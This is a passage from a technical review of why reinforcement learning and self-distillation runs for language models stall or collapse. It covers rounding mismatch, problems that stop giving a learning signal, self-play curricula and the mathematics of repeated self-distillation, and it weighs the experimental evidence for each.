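The most direct test is to remove the mismatch by making both programs produce identical probabilities. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes such a system and concludes that mismatch alone can destabilize training, though carefully tuned corrections can nearly match the system's performance. Ke and colleagues ran a similar system on the same two Qwen3 models that Zhang and colleagues had used, with the same initial learning rate, and training stayed stable. This suggests that the collapse doesn't start without a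 rounding difference. But the two groups trained on different problems, so the decisive experiment would be to repeat Zhang and colleagues' failed FP16 run with identical probabilities on both sides. Another collapse would mean that the mismatch was a symptom of some other instability, while stable training would mean that the small rounding differences left in FP16 were enough to cause the original collapse.

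It would also help to know whether rounding errors really grow during training. Li and colleagues separate them from the effect of outdated parameters by having the training program compute the token's probability a second time, with the parameters that the generating program used:

log(p_new / q) = log(p_new / p_old) + log(p_old / q)

Here q is the generating program's probability, and p_old and p_new are the training program's probabilities with the old and current parameters. The first term on the right measures how far the parameters have moved, and the second measures rounding. In their experiments, the rounding term stayed roughly constant while the first term grew.

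This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who used each batch for a single update, so outdated parameters can't explain why their mismatch grew. But Li and colleagues' runs lasted only 40 steps, and Zhang and colleagues saw the sharp rise around step 300. Tracking the rounding term through an entire collapse would resolve the conflict. The answer may also depend on the type of model. Qiu and colleagues saw the mismatch rise throughout training in a mixture-of-experts model, in both BF16 and the 8-bit format, but stay steady in a dense model with the correction on.

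The repair that works is also a clue to the cause. Li and colleagues tested a correction that subtracts the kind of false push calculated above for token X. With this correction, a small model reached 46.5% accuracy on number puzzles when the generating program used 8-bit arithmetic, the same as in training without the added mismatch. It reached only 12.2% when the generating program used outdated parameters instead. If this correction gets a stalled run improving again, the developer has some reason to suspect rounding.

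Finally, Ke and colleagues' result needs a test of whether it matters where the mismatch is reduced. In the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, fixing the position encoding reduced the average mismatch by 8.9%, and fixing the steps that rescale values between layers reduced it by 7.1%. They trained models with the position-encoding fix alone and with all three fixes, but not with the rescaling fix alone. If that run also stayed stable, a small reduction in mismatch might be enough wherever it occurs. If it collapsed, the position encoding would be especially sensitive to rounding, and the average mismatch would be a poor predictor of whether rounding errors will make a run collapse.

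## Training problems that stop teaching

A run can stall even when its generating and training programs agree, because the model has learned what it can from its training problems. RLVR compares each attempt's score with the average for that problem, so the model learns nothing from problems it always solves or never solves.

### Problems without a signal

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, and a checker awards 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows each attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward across all eight.

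| Correct attempts | Average reward | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | none to score | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | none to score |

All eight advantages can also be zero by chance when the model has almost mastered a problem. If it solves the problem nine times in ten, all eight attempts succeed with probability 0.9^8, or 43%.

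Many developers discard such problems and draw replacements until the batch is full. This gives the model something to learn from in every update, but it has to attempt more problems to fill each batch. In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) pooled about 78,000 mathematics problems from open datasets and had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, attempt each one eight times. The model had mixed results on only 12% of the problems. It failed 6% every time and solved the rest every time, so it would have to try about eight problems to find one it could learn from.

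These shares depend on the recipe as well as the problems. On a harder subset, raising the maximum answer length from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share of problems that gpt-oss-120b never solved from 33.1% to 10.6%. About two-thirds of the problems that had seemed impossible were therefore solvable with longer answers.

Training gpt-oss-120b on the whole collection raised its average on eight mathematics benchmarks by 1.1 points, while training on the best filtered subset raised it by 5.8. A developer who had tried only the full collection might have wrongly concluded that the model had little left to gain from these problems, because the useful ones were mixed in with many less useful ones.

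### New problems for a stalled model

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) is a recipe NVIDIA researchers developed for running RLVR much longer than usual. They used it to train ProRL-1.5B-v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, for 3,000 steps and more than 20,000 GPU-hours. The training set had about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, logic, science and instruction following. By the end, further training on the same problems brought little improvement, and researchers in three studies tried to get the model improving again.

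*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed problems with 400 small programs, called environments. Each environment generates unlimited problems of one type and checks the answers. For example, one gives the model a list of numbers to sort, and the list gets longer as the difficulty level rises. Training starts at the easiest level. Whenever the model gets at least 90% of its attempts right at the current top level, the environment adds a harder level, and once there are more than four levels, it drops the easiest.

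One experiment tested the value of adapting the difficulty by training a seven-billion-parameter model on sorting and on multiplication. When the difficulty was fixed at a low range, the share of problems that the model solved on some attempts but not others eventually fell to zero, and learning stopped. A wide fixed range supplied some of these problems, but far fewer than adaptive difficulty did, and the model learned less. Only the difficulty changed between these runs, so they are clean evidence that the choice of problems can by itself cause a plateau.

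ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained an average of 3.37 points on six benchmarks after about 1,100 GPU-hours of training on all 400 environments. A copy that continued training on the old problems gained 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU-hours.

This second comparison is less controlled. The ProRL team supplied the copy that continued on the old problems. Zeng and colleagues trained theirs with different software and a limit of 24,576 tokens per answer. The 3,600 GPU-hours match a run in the BroRL study, described below, that apparently had a limit of 16,384. Since Khatri and colleagues found that longer answers can raise the ceiling, some of the 3.37 points may come from answer length.

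Zeng and colleagues also compared the environments with a strong set of 103,000 mathematics problems, using identical settings and a model that had not yet had this kind of training. Training on the environments led to scores about two points higher. This is evidence that the new problems are good, but it doesn't test whether they can end a plateau.

The variety of training problems seems to matter more than the number. One environment can supply unlimited problems, yet models did better on unfamiliar types of problem when Zeng and colleagues increased the number of training environments from 1 to 4, 16 and 256. In *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*, Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) increased the variety of problems from 300 environments by combining them, for instance by feeding the output of one into the next. Training on the combined environments raised a 14-billion-parameter model's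 score on their benchmarks from 48.2 to 51.3, while training on the same number of problems from single environments raised it to 48.8.

### Turning text into problems

Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026), in *Golden Goose*, found that only about a quarter of the 136,000 ProRL problems still gave ProRL-1.5B-v2 mixed results in 16 attempts. To make new problems, they used proofs, textbook explanations and other material that RLVR normally can't use because no simple program can check it. They had GPT-5 remove an important passage from a solution and write plausible but wrong alternatives. The model being trained then picks the missing passage from a list, and a program can easily check its choice. This produced more than 700,000 problems.

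The researchers trained ProRL-1.5B-v2 for another 1,100 GPU-hours, with and without the new problems:

| Training data | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old problems only | +0.63 | +0.95 | +0.13 |
| Old and new problems | +2.71 | +2.12 | +3.48 |

The difference is largest in science, where existing problems with checkable answers are much scarcer than in mathematics and programming. On the same tests, the model that Zeng and colleagues trained on environments did well in mathematics but gained only 0.62 points in science. New problems therefore seem to help most with the skills they exercise, and a plateau in an average score can hide a shortage of problems in one subject.

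The format of a problem also determines whether a model can learn from it. Most of the mathematics problems were too easy with three answer options, because the model could eliminate the wrong ones. With nine options, the model solved more than 70% of the problems on some attempts but not others. When it had to write the missing passage itself, it failed every attempt at 83% of them, largely because it ignored the instruction and solved the whole problem from the beginning.

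Lu and colleagues then applied the ProRL recipe to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a larger and stronger model. It stalled after about 300 steps, whereas the smaller model had kept improving for more than 2,000.

| Benchmark | Before training | After 333 steps on old problems | 156 more steps on old problems | 270 more steps with new problems added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 68.2 | 71.7 | 70.4 | 73.8 |
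| Programming | 42.6 | 53.5 | 53.9 | 55.7 |
| Science | 60.3 | 64.4 | 62.9 | 66.8 |
| Logic puzzles | 34.0 | 80.1 | 81.1 | 81.3 |

The stronger model may have stalled early because it mastered the same problems sooner. It improved again with new problems, so the early stall doesn't show that it was closer to its own limit. But the two continuations in the table had different lengths, and the model had stalled only in mathematics and science. With the old problems, it was still improving in logic puzzles and, slightly, in programming.

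These results show that both models could still improve. They don't show whether the models could have improved without outside help, because GPT-5, a much stronger model, wrote the new problems.

### More attempts at the old problems

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, restarted training ProRL-1.5B-v2 without adding new problems, but had the model make 512 attempts at each problem instead of 16. They argued that the plateau was an artifact of too few attempts.

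Their argument starts from a formula for how one update changes the total probability that the model gives to correct tokens. The formula has three terms:

- The first covers correct tokens that appeared in the attempts. Training makes them more likely, partly at the expense of wrong tokens, so this term can't lower the total.
- The second covers wrong tokens that appeared. Training makes them less likely, and some of the probability they lose goes to correct tokens. This term can't lower the total either.
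- The third covers tokens that didn't appear in any attempt, and it can raise or lower the total. If the rewards in the batch are positive on balance, the update pushes all these tokens down, whether they are right or wrong. The total suffers if the missing correct tokens were likely ones and the missing wrong tokens were each unlikely.

For example, suppose correct token X has a probability of 5%, correct token Y has 60%, and 35 wrong tokens have 1% each. The model makes one attempt, produces X and earns a reward. According to the formula, the update lowers Y's probability by more than it raises X's, so rewarding this correct answer makes the model less likely to be right.

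More attempts shrink the third term because fewer tokens are never sampled. A token with a probability of 1% has an 85% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts, but only a 0.6% chance in 512. In the researchers' simulation with 128,000 possible tokens, no correct token lost probability when the number of attempts was very large.

The formula covers a single update and the choice of a single token. Real solutions are thousands of tokens long, and even 512 attempts sample very few of the possible solutions. The formula therefore gives a reason to expect that more attempts will help, but it can't predict how much.

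The gains in practice were small:

| Attempts per problem | Further training, in hours on 64 processors | Mathematics | Programming | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 | 56 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 123 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 512 | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

The mathematics score is an average of six benchmarks, and almost all of its rise came from one, the 30-problem AIME 2024 competition. The model with 512 attempts went from 49.6 to 57.5 on AIME, while its average on the other five benchmarks changed by less than 0.1 points. The gains in programming were spread more evenly.

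After about 140 hours, the run with 512 attempts led by 0.33 percentage points across more than 10,000 individual problems. Liu and colleagues found this difference highly significant, but their test accounts for variation between problems, not between training runs, and they compared only one run of each kind.

#### Changes in answer length and batch size

The original ProRL run had a context window of 8,192 tokens, which limited how much the model could write. Liu and colleagues doubled it to 16,384 for "all subsequent training phases". If this included the run with 16 attempts, as the wording suggests, the longer window doesn't explain why 512 attempts did better than 16.

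Neither run continued the original training unchanged, which affects the claim about the plateau. Tests with gpt-oss-120b showed that longer answers can make some otherwise impossible problems solvable. Still, the run with 16 attempts gained at most 0.4 points in mathematics, so the extra length wasn't enough for the model to improve quickly.

The runs also differed in batch size, which is a bigger difficulty. The run with 16 attempts used 512 problems per step, or 8,192 answers. The run with 512 attempts used 128 problems, or 65,536 answers, and Liu and colleagues raised the learning rate to suit the larger batch. Khatri and colleagues had found that larger batches can raise the ceiling, but that changing how a fixed batch is split between problems and attempts has almost no effect. The gain may therefore have come from the eightfold increase in batch size. A run with 16 attempts at each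 of 4,096 problems would match the larger batch and show whether the number of attempts per problem matters.

### Too little data or too few attempts

Both explanations can be right, because the number of attempts determines which problems are useful. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, then N attempts give mixed results with probability

1 − q^N − (1 − q)^N

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of mixed results in 16 attempts | Chance of mixed results in 512 attempts |
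|---|---|---|
| 0% or 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 1.6% | 40% |
| 1% or 99% | 15% | 99% |
| 10% or 90% | 81% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% |

More attempts can make a problem useful for training again if the model very rarely solves it or very rarely gets it wrong, but not if the model has no chance of solving it or is certain to solve it. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, increasing the number of attempts from 16 to 512 raised the share of answers that training could use from 41% to 62%. The remaining 38% came from problems where all 512 attempts had the same result. For those, a developer needs different problems or some other change to the recipe.

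New problems of the right difficulty also take less compute to learn from. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts needs hundreds of attempts for a reasonable chance of one success, while a handful are enough for a problem it solves half the time. Generating many answers to the same problem together almost doubled the number of answers per second, so the extra attempts took less time than their number suggests.

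None of the three studies compared the explanations directly. That would require training the model on old and new problems, with 16 and 512 attempts each, while keeping answer length and batch size fixed.

#### Had ProRL really leveled off?

Researchers who introduce a new method have an incentive to describe the old one as saturated, because this makes their gain look like a breakthrough instead of a faster way to get the same result. In August 2025, the ProRL team subtitled its report on ProRL's second version "Prolonged training validates RL scaling laws". By October, in the paper that introduced BroRL, several of the same people described that model as stuck on a plateau.

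The evidence for a plateau is also weaker than it looks. Liu and colleagues mention that gains from this kind of training grow roughly with the logarithm of training time. If so, going from 3,000 to 3,225 steps should bring only about a tenth of the gain from doubling the training. A rise of 0.4 or 0.5 points is therefore consistent with scores that are still climbing slowly. The fall in some scores by step 3,535 is better evidence of a stall, but it comes from a single run.

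New problems have the opposite advantage, because training on them starts on the steep part of a new curve. Zeng and colleagues trained on theirs for only about 1,100 GPU-hours, compared with 20,000 for the original run, so their gains may slow as the original run's did. The three studies show that ProRL-1.5B-v2 could improve further, but not that the old recipe had reached its ceiling.

### Problems that the model sets itself

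R-Zero is a self-play method in which a language model writes its own problems. It uses two copies of the model, called the challenger and the solver, and each round has two phases.

First, the challenger learns to write problems of the right difficulty while the solver stays fixed. The solver attempts each problem several times. If s is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, the challenger's reward is the smaller of s and 1 − s. The reward is highest when half of the attempts give that answer and zero when all of them do. The challenger also loses reward when a problem's wording resembles that of others in the same batch.

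Then the challenger stays fixed and the solver trains on the challenger's problems. The most common answer to each problem counts as correct, so the method needs neither human answers nor a checking program.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, followed R-Zero for five rounds. A four-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1 after three rounds, then fell almost all the way back, to 42.9, by the fifth.

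They attribute the decline to repetition that R-Zero's penalty misses. The penalty compares problems only within the current batch, so the challenger can return to problems from earlier rounds. It also compares only wording, so it can miss that a problem about chickens and rabbits needs the same equations as one about cars and wheels. When GPT-4o compared new problems with the most similar earlier ones, the share it judged equivalent rose from 71% to 84% as training went on, even though the penalty fell, which suggested growing variety.

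The R-Diverse method changes both parts of the penalty. It stores problems from all rounds and penalizes new ones that resemble them. To compare the skills involved, it uses a coding model to turn each problem into a short program with generic variable names, then measures how similar the programs are. Old problems also make up 30% of the solver's training data, to keep it from forgetting earlier skills.

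| Model | Before training | R-Zero, best score | R-Zero, round 5 | R-Diverse, round 3 | R-Diverse, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 | 50.7 | 52.6 |
| 8 billion parameters | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

The decline under R-Zero was much smaller in the larger model, so the collapse to the starting level may be limited to the smaller one. In the smaller model, removing the memory penalty from R-Diverse lowered the final score to 49.6, and removing the comparison of skills lowered it to 50.5, so either part alone seems to prevent most of the decline. Repetition remained common under R-Diverse. At the end, GPT-4o classified 53% of new problems as equivalent to earlier ones.

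#### Curriculum collapse

In *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, Mishra (2026) calls this narrowing of the problems "curriculum collapse". He divided mathematics into 128 topics by grouping similar problems from a standard dataset. The untrained model wrote problems in 89 of these topics, but after R-Zero training the challenger covered only 65. One topic had 951 problems, nearly all about whether one polynomial divides another.

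Mishra's method, Prism, gives the challenger a bonus for topics it has rarely visited and starts each new challenger from the latest solver. Its problems covered 107 topics, but the solver's score on a 500-problem test rose only from 79.6% to 81.0%, a gain of seven problems. The score was 78.3% with a much smaller bonus and 78.8% with a larger one, both below R-Zero's. The evidence that R-Zero's problems become narrower is therefore much stronger than the evidence that Prism improves the solver.

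The comparison may not be an independent replication either. Mishra describes the R-Zero scores as coming from a new implementation, but on five of the seven benchmarks they match Li and colleagues' figures to the second decimal place. Two separate training runs would be very unlikely to agree so closely.

#### A different diagnosis

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) argue in *J-Zero* that scoring limits such loops. They add a judge, a model that grades answers, so that the loop can also train on tasks without a single right answer, such as creative writing. After each round, the judge trains on pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the loop produced it. For example, the solver's answer should be better than the challenger's, since only the solver has trained to answer well.

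A four-billion-parameter model improved through all ten rounds under this method. When the researchers froze the judge, the model matched those gains for about three rounds and then leveled off. It finished 1.7 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones. Chu and colleagues conclude that the solver had improved until a fixed judge could no longer tell good answers from better ones.

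J-Zero kept a repetition penalty that compares only wording within a batch, the kind that Li and colleagues blame for R-Zero's decline. R-Diverse kept R-Zero's use of a majority vote to determine correct answers. Both improved for longer than R-Zero, so neither weak scoring nor a weak repetition penalty makes an early decline inevitable. But the two methods also differ in other ways. J-Zero's judge started as an existing reward model from outside the loop, which probably gave the solver better information than a majority vote could.

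Chu and colleagues' evidence that R-Zero stalls is limited because they stopped each method as soon as its average fell on either type of task, so one unlucky round was enough to make a method look as if it had stopped improving. R-Zero peaked at round two in their experiments and at round three in Li and colleagues'.

### New problems from old failures

In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu and colleagues used the problems that a model never solves to guide what it should practice. They took 98 problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed in all eight attempts, leaving out cases where it had run out of space. They then showed the model one easier, related problem with its solution, after checking that this didn't reveal the answer to the original. The model now solved 78 of the 98 problems at least once, and its average success rate rose from zero to 46.9%, so failing all eight attempts had been weak evidence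 that a problem was beyond its ability.

Their synthesis method applies the same idea to training. Stronger models break a difficult problem into easier parts, write new versions of the parts and combine them into new problems. The method keeps a new problem only if the target model solves it in some but not all of eight attempts and completes at least one correct answer within the length limit.

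Asking a stronger model for variations did not work as well. In a controlled comparison, gpt-oss-120b scored 65.3 after training on the original problems, 63.9 after training on the variations and 69.2 after training on problems from the new method. The variations often changed only surface details, much like the problems R-Zero's challenger wrote.

In the main experiment, the new problems raised gpt-oss-120b's average by 8.6 points, from 61.2 to 69.8. Filtering the old collection raised it by 5.8 points, so about two-thirds of the gain was available without writing any new problems. The rest depended on stronger models that could solve what gpt-oss-120b could not, and a model training only on its own problems doesn't have that help.

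## Why repeated self-distillation stops helping

Pure self-distillation gives a model nothing new to practice on, unlike training in which the model writes its own problems. The first model learns from the labels in a dataset, the second learns to reproduce the first one's predictions on the same data, the third learns from the second, and so on. Even so, the second or third model is often better than the first. After that the gains usually stop, and further rounds can do harm. A short calculation shows why this happens for one simple kind of model.

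### The exact solution for ridge regression

Kernel ridge regression fits a function to noisy data while penalizing complicated functions. It treats the labels as a sum of independent patterns across the training examples. Each pattern has an eigenvalue v, which is large if the pattern varies smoothly between similar examples and small if it jumps about. Suppose the labels contain an amount y of some pattern. The model then picks the amount f that minimizes

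(y − f)² + c × f²/v

The first term is the misfit. The second is the penalty, and c sets its overall strength. Setting the derivative to zero gives

f = y × v/(v + c)

The next model receives f where the first received y, so each further round multiplies the amount by v/(v + c) again. Counting the first fit as round one, t rounds leave

y × (v/(v + c))^t

With c = 0.1, a pattern with v = 1 keeps 91% of its size in each round and about 62% after five rounds, while a pattern with v = 0.1 keeps half in each round and about 3% after five.

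Random errors in the labels affect all patterns about equally, while the true relationship usually lies mostly in patterns with large eigenvalues. The early rounds therefore remove mostly noise. Once little noise is left, the same multiplication keeps shrinking the signal. The table shows this for an invented case. One pattern has v = 1 and a true size of 1, and twenty patterns have v = 0.1 and a true size of zero. Label errors add noise with a variance of 0.04 to every pattern.

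| Round | Kept at v = 1 | Kept at v = 0.1 | Error from lost signal | Error from noise | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 50% | 0.008 | 0.233 | 0.241 |
| 2 | 83% | 25% | 0.030 | 0.077 | 0.107 |
| 3 | 75% | 12.5% | 0.062 | 0.035 | 0.097 |
| 5 | 62% | 3% | 0.144 | 0.016 | 0.160 |
| 10 | 39% | 0.1% | 0.378 | 0.006 | 0.384 |

In *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) showed mathematically that, for a broad class of regression problems, a few rounds of self-distillation reduce overfitting but more rounds cause underfitting. An underfit model is too simple to capture the real relationship in the data.

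Repeating the fit helps more than increasing the penalty would. In the example, the best single fit, with c of about 0.3, has an error of 0.127, worse than three rounds at c = 0.1. A single fit would need c = 0.7 to cut the noisy patterns to 12.5%, and it would keep only 59% of the real pattern, compared with 75% after the three rounds.

This recipe uses the same penalty in every round and never returns to the original labels. The decline after round three is certain under those two conditions, but a developer can change both.

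### Averaging away wrong labels

Classification behaves in a similar way. Jeong and Chung (2024), in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*, found that self-distillation averages the labels of similar examples. In their simplified model, the prediction for a training example after t rounds is a mixture of three things:

- the label that came with the example, with weight p^t
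- the average label of all examples in its true class, with weight q^t − p^t
- an equal guess across all classes, with weight 1 − q^t

Both p and q are below 1, and q is the larger, because examples of the same class resemble each other. The example's own label therefore fades faster than the class average. Every mislabeled example gets the right answer once, in each class,

share of correct labels − share of the most common wrong label > 1 / ((q/p)^t − 1)

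One of their simulations has ten classes, with p at about 0.49 and q at about 0.66. With these values, the condition implies that the model can correct the wrong labels after three rounds if up to about 27% of labels are randomly wrong. This limit rises to about 63% after five rounds and 85% after ten. It can't exceed 90% however many rounds are run, because at 90% the correct label is no more common than any other.

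By this condition, an extra round never turns a right answer into a wrong one, but the right class's lead shrinks. With half the labels wrong, that lead is only about a hundredth of a percentage point after 20 rounds, so a tiny disturbance could make the answer wrong.

Jeong and Chung also trained a classifier on photographs in 100 categories after making 80% of the labels wrong. Its accuracy was 42.7% after the first fit and 44.8%, 44.9% and 45.3% in the next three rounds. When they instead kept only the teacher's two most likely categories for each photograph and gave each a weight of one half, a single round of distillation reached 47.5%. The model and the photographs were the same, so the stall at about 45% came from the form of the teacher's labels. With 70% wrong labels, however, ordinary rounds did slightly better than the two-category targets.

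### What to tune in each round

Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025), in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, asked how well repeated self-distillation can do with the best penalty for each round. Their model separates two overlapping clouds of points with a flat boundary. In the main example, 40% of the training labels are wrong. With at least ten training examples per input dimension, three rounds of distillation after the first fit brought the error close to that of a model trained on clean labels. A plateau at that point is real, because almost no damage from the wrong labels remains. With fewer than about 0.2 examples per dimension, even ten rounds hardly helped, because the first model was too poor to correct anything.

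Repeated self-distillation can also ruin the same model if it is poorly tuned. When Takanami and colleagues kept the penalty extremely strong in every round, the signal peaked within the first few rounds while the random part of the predictions kept growing. If the data are scarce or noisy enough, the model's predictions eventually become no better than chance. Stopping when the signal peaked worked almost as well as tuning everything.

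Classes of unequal size cause a further problem. The penalty shrinks the model's weights but not its bias, the constant that shifts the boundary toward one class. After a few rounds the bias dominates, and the model puts most examples in the same class. Holding the bias at its value from the first fit let the model keep improving. These results come from a non-rigorous technique in statistical physics, but simulations agree with them.

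Another choice is how much weight the original labels keep. A student can train on the target

ξ × (teacher's prediction) + (1 − ξ) × (original label)

and pure self-distillation sets ξ to 1. Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, analyzed a single round of linear regression. Between 0 and 1, raising ξ reduces the error from noise but increases the systematic error. The best value rises with the amount of noise and can exceed 1, which gives the original labels a negative weight.

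In *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, Pareek, Du and Oh (2024) allowed a different ξ in each round. Each extra round then adds one adjustable number to how the final model shrinks the patterns. If the eigenvalues are all different and there are as many rounds as patterns, the model can shrink each pattern by the ideal amount. Well-tuned extra rounds can't make the model worse, because some setting always reproduces the model with fewer rounds.

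In the best case, repeated self-distillation reduces the excess risk (the error beyond what noise makes unavoidable) to as little as that of the best ordinary ridge regression divided by the number of input variables. This requires the true relationship to lie along a single pattern. If the relationship is spread equally over all patterns, or all the eigenvalues are equal, no number of rounds can beat a well-tuned ridge regression.

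Results on real data also varied. On an air-quality dataset, the error was 2.01 for tuned ridge regression, 1.99 after one tuned round of self-distillation and 1.06 after two, a reduction of 47%. On a household energy-use dataset, self-distillation brought no improvement.

The air-quality gain, though, came from training the student to exaggerate whatever its teacher had missed, which is hardly imitation. The best ξ in the second round was −16.2, which makes the target 17.2 times the label minus 16.2 times the previous model's prediction. A search limited to the usual range of 0 to 1 would not have found this setting.

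If the developer fixed the penalty and discarded the labels, a plateau after two or three rounds is therefore weak evidence about the model or the data. To test whether the plateau is real, the developer would need to tune the penalty and the weight given to the labels on held-out data, and hold the bias fixed if the classes are unequal. If tuned rounds also bring no improvement, as with the energy data, this kind of self-distillation probably won't help.

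### Language models with a better-informed teacher

With language models, the teacher is often a copy of the student that receives extra information, so an update can teach the student something new. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* introduces on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), which gives the teacher a reference solution. Hübotter and colleagues introduced self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO) within days of OPSD. SDPO gives the teacher a correct attempt by the student or feedback such as an error message.

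*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, August 2026), a review of the field, reports promising early results. In mathematics, OPSD matched or beat ordinary RLVR with one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while RLVR made eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each. SDPO scored 48.8% on a coding benchmark, against 41.2% for RLVR.

#### Lost expressions of uncertainty

In March 2026, Kim, Luo and colleagues reported in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that SDPO could make models worse at mathematics. They traced the decline to the loss of words such as "wait" and "maybe", which often come just before a model reconsiders a step.

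First they varied what a seven-billion-parameter model received along with 100 difficult problems, and counted ten such words in its answers.

| Extra information | Share correct | Tokens per answer | Uncertainty words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without the reasoning that led to it | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model wrote after reading the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
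| Full solution with all the reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Training the model on 800 of its own correct answers lowered its score on the AIME 2024 competition from 54.8% to 51.0% when it had written them without help, and to 20.2% when it had written them with the full solution in view. Because all the answers were correct, wrong answers can't explain the fall. The second set taught the model to write as if it had a solution in front of it.

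SDPO did similar damage. When the teacher received the full solution as extra information, the model's score on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%, while ordinary RLVR raised it slightly. Removing the reasoning from the solution made the drop smaller, but the model still ended below its starting score.

To test whether the missing words caused the decline, Kim and colleagues penalized the ten words during ordinary RLVR. Answers became shorter and scores fell, though by less than under SDPO. This is good evidence that suppressing the words does harm, but it doesn't show that they account for the whole loss, and the shorter reasoning may have contributed to the drop in scores.

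In another of their experiments, the one closest to repeated rounds, a teacher that slowly followed the student's parameters did more damage than one frozen at the start. The student learns to write more confidently, which makes the next version of the teacher even more confident.

They also varied the number of training problems from 1 to 512. With up to 128, SDPO quickly reached high training scores, with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind RLVR. On competition problems from outside the training set, SDPO hurt performance more when there were fewer training problems. This may explain why SDPO had looked so good in chemistry, where the questions come in only six types and the test uses the same six.

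#### Gains that don't reach new problems

*Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in the coding results. The original SDPO experiment used the same 131 problems for training and testing, and held back only some of the checks on each program. Adhinarta and colleagues trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half, with four runs per method. The table shows the change in percentage points after 200 steps, using held-back checks for the training problems.

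| Model | SDPO, training problems | SDPO, new problems | RLVR, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

On about 65 new problems, a loss of 2.5 points amounts to fewer than two problems, so the small declines in the Qwen models are weak evidence by themselves. The gap between the methods is stronger evidence because it was at least five points in all three models.

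SDPO also stopped improving sooner. On the training problems, it led RLVR at first with both Qwen models, but RLVR overtook it after about 160 steps. The original comparison had stopped at about 80 steps, so SDPO's faster start had looked like a lasting advantage.

The same pattern appeared in science. After SDPO training on one of four sciences, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy in the other subjects fell by 7 to 17 points, while RLVR raised it by about one point. In the training subject, the two methods did about equally well on average.

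Adhinarta and colleagues tested whether the reference solution helps in OPSD. Qwen3-8B can answer directly or reason at length first in a "thinking" mode, which OPSD turns on for the teacher and off for the student. The student's average score on three mathematics competitions rose from 19.3% to 33.1% when the teacher had the right solution, to 33.2% when it had the solution to a different problem, and to 44.6% when it had no solution. When the teacher's thinking mode was also off, the student hardly improved. With the teacher's thinking mode on, the student had learned to reason at length even with its own mode off, and the solution contributed nothing to that.

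The amount of reasoning in the solution may explain most of the difference between this result and that of Kim and colleagues, who found that the extra information had a large effect. In their experiments, too, a bare solution changed the model's writing only a little, while a complete record of the reasoning changed it a great deal.

Adhinarta and colleagues also compared the direction of each method's updates with the direction that would raise scores on new problems. In Qwen3-8B, the updates from SDPO and OPSD both pointed slightly away from it. OPSD with a thinking teacher still brought large gains, so this measure, which they took before any training, is a poor guide to the result of a full run.

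#### Remedies

Robert and Qader group the proposed remedies by what the teacher receives, which tokens the student learns from, and when the teacher changes. They argue that giving the teacher extra information helps only if the student could work out that information when answering alone. A hint or a plan may meet this condition, but a final answer doesn't.

The best evidence for changing the information given to the teacher comes from a cited study by Kara and Ersoy. A separate critic model copied the correct steps of the student's attempt and rewrote only the wrong ones. A student whose teacher saw this critique scored 5.3 points higher than one whose teacher saw the reference solution, and 16.1 points higher than one trained with RLVR. But because the critic was a separate model, the result doesn't show what a model can do with its own feedback.

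Learning from fewer tokens also has some support. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) estimated how often each possible next token led to a correct answer, then checked whether the teacher favored the successful ones. Its guidance was mostly noise on correct attempts and more useful on attempts that ended in a wrong answer. The best extra information also depended on model size. A summary of the solution suited a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but a 0.6-billion-parameter model did slightly better with every step written out. These results measure the teacher's guidance rather than the effects of training, so they suggest a remedy without testing it.

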